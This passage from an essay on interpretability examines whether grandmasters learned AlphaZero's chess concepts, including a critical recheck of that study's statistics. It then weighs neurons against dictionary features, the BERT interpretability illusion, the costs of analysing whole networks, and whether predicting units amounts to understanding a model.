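A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than grandmasters' games do, though perhaps only slightly. Some player may still have had the idea before. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because a complex new idea nearly always resembles a familiar one. They argue that such an idea can still be new if it combines familiar ideas in an unusual way.

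### The grandmasters' scores

The four players were in the top 0.004% of ranked players worldwide, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts. The study had three phases.

In the first phase, players chose a move in each of four puzzles per concept, and the move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They never named or described the concepts, so the players had to work them out from the moves.

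| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and found some new or unnatural. They also found the puzzles very complicated. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, one player said the idea was very nice but hard to spot.

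### A bishop move that seems to waste time

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to the square e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as chess teachers recommend. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is one square further forward, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

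The pawn makes a difference several moves later. Black castles, which puts the king behind that pawn. After some captures in the centre, a black bishop attacks White's queen. White takes a knight instead of saving the queen, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White is better after this trade because the pawn on h6 has weakened the king's defences, even though players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and a bishop at three each. White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

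Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, which prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. The grandmaster missed this one too. Schut and colleagues say the puzzles share a quiet move that improves a piece's position and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. Comparing the concept with known ones, they found that it was related to gaining space on the board. But they admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common, so nobody could have written the players an instruction sheet like the one for chick sexing.

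The player who studied this concept went from none of four puzzles correct to two of four. A correct answer required only the first move. Provoking a pawn to advance is a well-known idea, so someone could have moved the bishop to g5 for that reason without seeing the queen sacrifice.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. But they also report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero.

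That standard error seems too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and the total gain was 11 puzzles. The least variable set of changes that fits these facts is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one. Its standard deviation is 1.14, so the standard error is at least

1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

This puts the gain no more than 2.7 standard errors above zero. A rougher check ignores the size of the changes. If each of the ten concept scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but far less certain than the published figure suggests. The new puzzles might also have been a little easier, since four puzzles are too few for random division to reliably balance their difficulty.

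Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the players had learned the concepts. The puzzles came from positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the natural move was often wrong. Someone who had just seen AlphaZero's answers to 12 of them might distrust natural moves in general and look harder for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level are less prone to it because they always look for moves that aren't obvious. The first grandmaster's score of 0 out of 12 suggests that at least this player could have changed their approach in this way.

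The study had no control group of players, although the researchers had used a control for the networks. A second group of grandmasters would be hard to recruit, but the four players could have served as controls for one another. Each could have finished by solving puzzles for a concept that only another player had studied. If they had improved just as much on those, they would have learned how to approach AlphaZero puzzles in general rather than any particular concept.

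Players could also have done well on the test without understanding a concept, by recognising similar positions and copying the kind of move AlphaZero had played there. Every test puzzle was an example of a concept the player had studied, so players never had to decide whether the concept applied. A harder test would include near misses, such as a position that looks like the bishop puzzle but where moving to g5 really does waste time.

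### How this differs from guessing an activation

The grandmasters learned from a direction inside the network, but unlike players of the guessing game, they never saw its value. They saw a better line of play and had to work out what made it better. They were predicting AlphaZero's final choice, which depends on the search and on many other directions. In this respect, their task was more like predicting a whole model's outputs than predicting one unit's activation.

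The researchers had also removed nearly all the concepts that a network couldn't learn from examples, whereas a unit picked at random for the guessing game might be unlearnable. And the players had decades of chess knowledge, so a grandmaster who sees a bishop provoke a pawn move already knows why the pawn's position might matter.

Chess players could also play the guessing game. They could choose which of two continuations from the same position has the higher value of v · z, or guess the value for a single position and then see the true one. Comparing their scores in the game with their choice of moves would show whether people who find AlphaZero's moves have also learned to recognise the direction the researchers used to select the puzzles.

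### Later work on teaching people what machines know

Later descriptions of the study are often bolder than the original. In a summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin writes that the grandmasters learned concepts "that humans had never discovered". *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of a newer chess network, calls them machine-specific concepts that can be transferred to people. The evidence that the concepts were new and that the grandmasters learned them is weaker than these descriptions suggest.

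Two experiments published in 2025 included comparison groups, although neither taught people a direction from inside a network. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), some chains of people began by learning from machine agents, and others consisted only of people. Both kinds of chain started equal. In the first generation to learn from the machines, people earned about 405 more units of reward than people in the human-only chains. By the fourth generation, the advantage was about 229 units (95% interval 56 to 383). Practice alone can't explain a difference between the groups, so this is better evidence than the chess study that people can learn something useful from a machine. The experiment measured how well people did the task but didn't test whether they understood the machine.

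*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) is named after a standard that requires a system to help people perform better than they would by studying examples on their own. Participants practised on electrical circuits and took a test on two other subjects with a similar structure. The skill was choosing which example would be most informative to look at next. One group taught itself, another had explanations that a language model had helped to generate, and a third had short explanations by experts. The study concludes that the language model's explanations weren't yet good enough to teach this skill. The grandmaster study had no control group, so it can't show whether AlphaZero's concepts meet the same standard.

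It is also unclear how widely the chess concepts apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. It examines a different network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, a version that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. If AlphaZero's concepts also depend on familiar arrangements, even a player who learned one perfectly would have learned something quite narrow.

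Schut and colleagues suggest making the lessons interactive, so that players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. Kim, who also worked on the chess study, extends this idea with Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model that would talk with a player, work out what the player already understands and design puzzles slightly beyond that level. It could also make up a name for a new concept, so that they could discuss it without forcing it into existing chess vocabulary.

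A tutor like this might have told the player who missed the bishop move why the pawn mattered. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, its teaching would be harder to evaluate because the learner's replies would change the lesson. Two grandmasters studying the same concept could have quite different conversations, so a difference in their scores might come from the players, the concept or what the tutor said.

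## Whether predicting units adds up to understanding the model

Even if people could learn through practice to predict almost any unit, this would help them understand the whole network only if several other things were true. The units must be sensible pieces to divide the network into, and a player's skill must hold on inputs unlike those in the game. Knowing when a unit activates must also reveal something about its effect on the output. People must be able to cover enough units and work out how they fit together, and being able to predict units must count as understanding them.

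### Neurons or dictionary features

Anyone with a copy of the network can read its neurons' activations, which makes neurons convenient to predict, but many are polysemantic. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested whether people find dictionary features easier to predict than neurons. They recruited 481 people online for three experiments with the two-choice task and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed it successfully. Each person judged either neurons or dictionary features, with a different unit in each of 40 trials.

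The researchers started with 80 neurons from each of two image models, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. To find a dictionary feature to compare with each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used them to learn ten directions in the neuron's layer. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. They found the directions by matrix factorization instead of with a sparse autoencoder:

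A ≈ Z × Dᵀ

Each row of A contains the layer's activations for one image. The columns of D are the ten directions, and Z gives the amount of each direction in each image. No number in D or Z can be negative, so the method can only add directions, not subtract them.

| Model | Low-activation reference images | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | any | 78.8% | 83.5% |
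| ResNet-50 | similar objects to the high-activation images | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | similar objects to the high-activation images | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The experiments in the second and third rows made it harder to choose by elimination. If the high-activation images showed monkeys, for example, the researchers looked for low-activation images that also showed monkeys or related animals. For ResNet-50, the advantage of dictionary features grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. Elimination therefore probably doesn't explain the advantage, although the researchers thought their control had only partly worked. After the earlier correction for lucky guesses, scores of 76.2% and 85.1% mean that people knew the answer 52% and 70% of the time.

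The models' decisions depended on the dictionary features at least as much as on the neurons, so the features people predicted well were ones the models used. But each feature was only one of ten directions learned from a neuron's top images, so someone who could predict it might still know only part of what the neuron responds to. Splitting a difficult unit produces units that are easier to predict, but there are more of them to predict.

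The proposal already suggests separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons before people try to predict them, and these experiments support that. The game needs only one number per input, so it would work just as well with dictionary features.

A more serious doubt is whether the network uses the features that researchers find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but they recovered mainly the most common features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

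Korznikov and colleagues then used activations from real language models, for which nobody knows the true features. They compared normal autoencoders with partly random versions. In one version, every direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, and the normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

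The result means that a feature can seem interpretable without being a natural part of the network. It doesn't prove that dictionary features are arbitrary, because the 37-degree limit leaves a lot of room for learning. People could likewise score highly in the guessing game by learning to predict a direction that the network never uses. Korznikov and colleagues also cite 2025 studies in which the results of sparse autoencoders depended heavily on their settings and random starting points. A player might therefore learn to predict a feature that has no close match in the next autoencoder. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorization partly because it is more stable.

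Neurons may also be more useful units of analysis than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could produce a particular behaviour in a language model, and needed no more neurons than dictionary features. They argue that earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by measuring a layer's output after the layer had mixed its neurons together. This doesn't show that people can easily predict what activates a neuron, but it is a reason to keep studying neurons for now.

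### One neuron with several themes

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe the BERT neuron that seemed to respond to song lyrics, dates or taking objects out of containers, depending on the dataset. They call this an illusion because the examples from any one dataset seem to show a single, clear meaning.

To find out how common the illusion was, two people examined sets of ten sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages chosen for answering questions, other Wikipedia text, and novels. Each set contained either the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that scored highest on a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. The neurons had an average of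 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and each neuron in the study is one of those coordinates. Sentences from the same source cluster together, and within a cluster, similar sentences are close to one another. The sentences that activate a neuron most are therefore neighbours at one edge of their cluster and tend to have something in common.

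Ranking a country's towns by how far east they are would similarly produce a list with an obvious theme that doesn't explain what the ranking measures. The easternmost towns in Norway are Arctic fishing ports, while those in Brazil are warm and have beaches.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some meaning that carried over between sources. They checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. In each source, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. About 5.9% of pairs had the same trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages, compared with about 3.1% expected by chance if the trends in the two sources were unrelated.

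The guessing game partly protects players against the illusion, because they see the whole range of activations and the designers can mix text from different sources. Mixing the sources wouldn't be enough if players saw only the top examples. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two sources, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. When they didn't overlap, a combined top ten would contain sentences from just one source.

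*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why the neurons it studies may avoid the illusion. Each neuron predicts a particular next token, so it should behave more consistently, and the paper uses a varied collection of text. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could remain if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text.

The illusion may also be weaker for other neurons. The BERT neurons are coordinates of a summary of the whole sentence and don't have their own activation functions, which may be why random directions seemed just as meaningful. Neurons inside a layer each have an activation function, which makes the network's features somewhat more likely to line up with them.

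Even with varied text, a player could learn a separate rule for each source, such as "songs in questions and dates on Wikipedia". These rules wouldn't cover a recipe or a legal contract, so the test would still need a source that players hadn't practised on.

### What a unit does after it activates

As with the "ice cream" neuron, someone can predict an activation without knowing its effect on later layers. Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, but one adds half its activation to the input of a later unit and the other subtracts half. Their activations are the same for every possible input, so a player would get the same score on both, even though they have opposite effects on the later unit.

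Real units can also have effects that their inputs don't suggest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition, and makes the model more likely to write about war. A player who saw only the activations would have no particular reason to think of this connection, though it makes sense in light of trade wars and bidding wars. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a smaller example, a feature that activates on words such as "on" and mainly helps produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of".

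Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on what activates a feature with descriptions based on the words it promotes. Among 100 features whose descriptions passed tests of both kinds, the two descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. For another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and the remaining 13% had no clear connection. So what activates a feature is often a good clue to its effect, but a player couldn't rely on it.

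A unit can also contain information that the model doesn't use. The causal test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* can detect this. Suppose a neuron seems to represent years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Researchers rerun the model on that text, but replace the neuron's activation with the one it has when the year in the text is 1999. If the model depends on this neuron for the year, it should answer 2000. If it still answers 2024, someone who can predict the neuron has learned what it contains, but not how the model gets its answer.

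The game could also cover how a unit affects the model's output. In one kind of round, players might guess which words become more likely when researchers increase a unit's activation. Or the game could show players a list of the words that the unit promotes directly, which takes a single matrix multiplication to produce. These lists are less useful for early layers, where a unit mostly acts through other units. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, descriptions that combined information about inputs and outputs usually did best at both.

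For units with simple effects, players should probably start with the output. Paulo and colleagues point out that an explainer only has to notice a simple pattern in the words such a unit produces. Predicting when it activates is harder because it requires approximating all the computation the model has done up to that point.

### Connected units

Predicting several connected units could teach players something about how a model reaches an answer. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including neurons for Dallas, Texas, outputting a capital, and outputting "Austin".

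The researchers then changed the activations of each group. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing any of the other groups also changed the model's top answer, except for the group associated with states in general. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

Someone who could simulate these groups together would have an account of how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If the model gave the wrong capital, they could also check whether it had failed to identify the state or had identified Texas but failed to find its capital.

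But a player could predict both the Texas and Austin neurons without learning that the Texas neurons affect the Austin neurons. Both activate when the question mentions Dallas, so the player can work out each activation from the text. To learn about the connection, the player has to see how the Austin neurons respond when researchers change the Texas neurons but keep the text the same. Levels with connected units should therefore include rounds like "the Texas neurons are now at zero, so guess the Austin neurons".

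### Covering a whole network

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is about 30 responses per unit, at 12 cents per response.

Those responses would only measure how well people do after a quick look at some reference images. Training someone to predict a unit would take longer. If it took an hour, enough for 720 five-second guesses, the totals would be as follows, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

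| Units | Number | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet units | about 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Neurons in Gemma 2 2B | 239,616 | 120 |
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | 154 |
| Dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B | about 1.9 million | 958 |

The neuron count for Gemma, a small language model from Google, comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). The last row assumes that each of Gemma's 26 layers has a dictionary of 73,728 features, the size that Korznikov and colleagues used. Dictionary features may be easier to learn, but Gemma would have eight times as many of them as neurons.

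Training people to predict every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $3.7 million at $12 an hour, and 154 people could finish in a year. A large AI company could afford that, so money isn't necessarily the main obstacle. But each person would be able to predict only about 2,000 neurons, so nobody would be able to predict the whole model. They would have to combine what they knew, which would be difficult if much of it was intuition. Current models are also far larger than GPT-2 XL.

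A better reply is that people may only need to learn a few important units. Arora and colleagues tested this with a simple grammar task, in which Llama has to continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They kept the normal activations of a small set of neurons and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

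faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with every neuron at its average) / (normal preference − preference with every neuron at its average)

A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. If each neuron took an hour to learn, one person could learn them all in five weeks of full-time work.

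That is manageable, but it covers only one grammatical rule in short, formulaic sentences. The question about Dallas involved 257 neurons, and the simple explanation of the answer used only the 23 that the researchers chose by hand. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

This approach also requires somebody to choose a behaviour before looking for the neurons behind it. It could help people understand how a model makes verbs agree or finds state capitals, but it wouldn't reveal a behaviour nobody had thought to look for. Exploring units at random might, but people could cover only a small share of them. Automated explanations can cover far more units, and could help people find the ones that look strange or important.

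### Whether a good predictor understands

Philosophers have long disagreed about how closely prediction and explanation are connected. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that they have the same logical structure. Both derive an event from general laws and the facts of the case, and they differ mainly in whether we already know the event happened. If they are right, a player who predicts activations by applying a correct rule can also explain them.

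A common objection is that people can predict something without understanding it. A sudden fall in a barometer's reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but it doesn't explain the storm, and pushing the needle down won't cause one. Similarly, a player could predict when the "love the" neuron activates from the exclamation marks in craft comments. The guesses might be good as long as enthusiastic comments had exclamation marks, but the player would be wrong about why the neuron activates.

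The best reply is to make the prediction test harder. If the game removes only the exclamation marks, a player who wrongly thinks the unit responds to them will guess too low and discover the mistake. Someone who can predict the results of many such edits has learned much more than which things tend to occur together, and is much closer to explaining the unit than someone who can only predict its activation on ordinary text.

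Predictions are also easier to test than a feeling of understanding, and they can guide interventions. Someone who can predict how a unit will respond to an edit, and how the model will respond to the unit, can choose edits that have a desired effect. But being able to change a model's behavior doesn't always go with being able to predict it. In the hotel-review experiment, people learned to change BERT's labels without getting better at predicting them.

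The strongest argument against treating prediction as understanding is that a copy of the network predicts every unit perfectly, yet having a second copy of GPT-2 doesn't help anyone understand it better. A player who had learned only to produce the right numbers would be more like that copy than like someone who understands the network. For a person's predictions to amount to understanding, the person must also be able to do something else, such as notice what two units have in common, recognise when a prediction is likely to fail or connect a unit to what they already know about the world.

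Many skilled people, like the chick sexers, can't fully describe what they know. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing a set of facts about it. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words, such as how to recognise a face. On their accounts, a player who can't state a rule may still know something about the unit. We would normally say that an experienced doctor understands an illness even if the doctor can't list every sign that led to the diagnosis.

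But interpretability is usually meant to tell other people something about a model. Polanyi thought that skills nobody can fully specify pass from master to apprentice by example. The game could pass on a skill in this way, because a new player can practise on the same unit and get the same feedback. Each new player would need another hour, though, while anyone can read "fork, but not knife or spoon" in a few seconds. No one lives long enough to practise for an hour on each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, so anyone who wanted to understand the whole model would have to learn about most of them from what other people had managed to write down.
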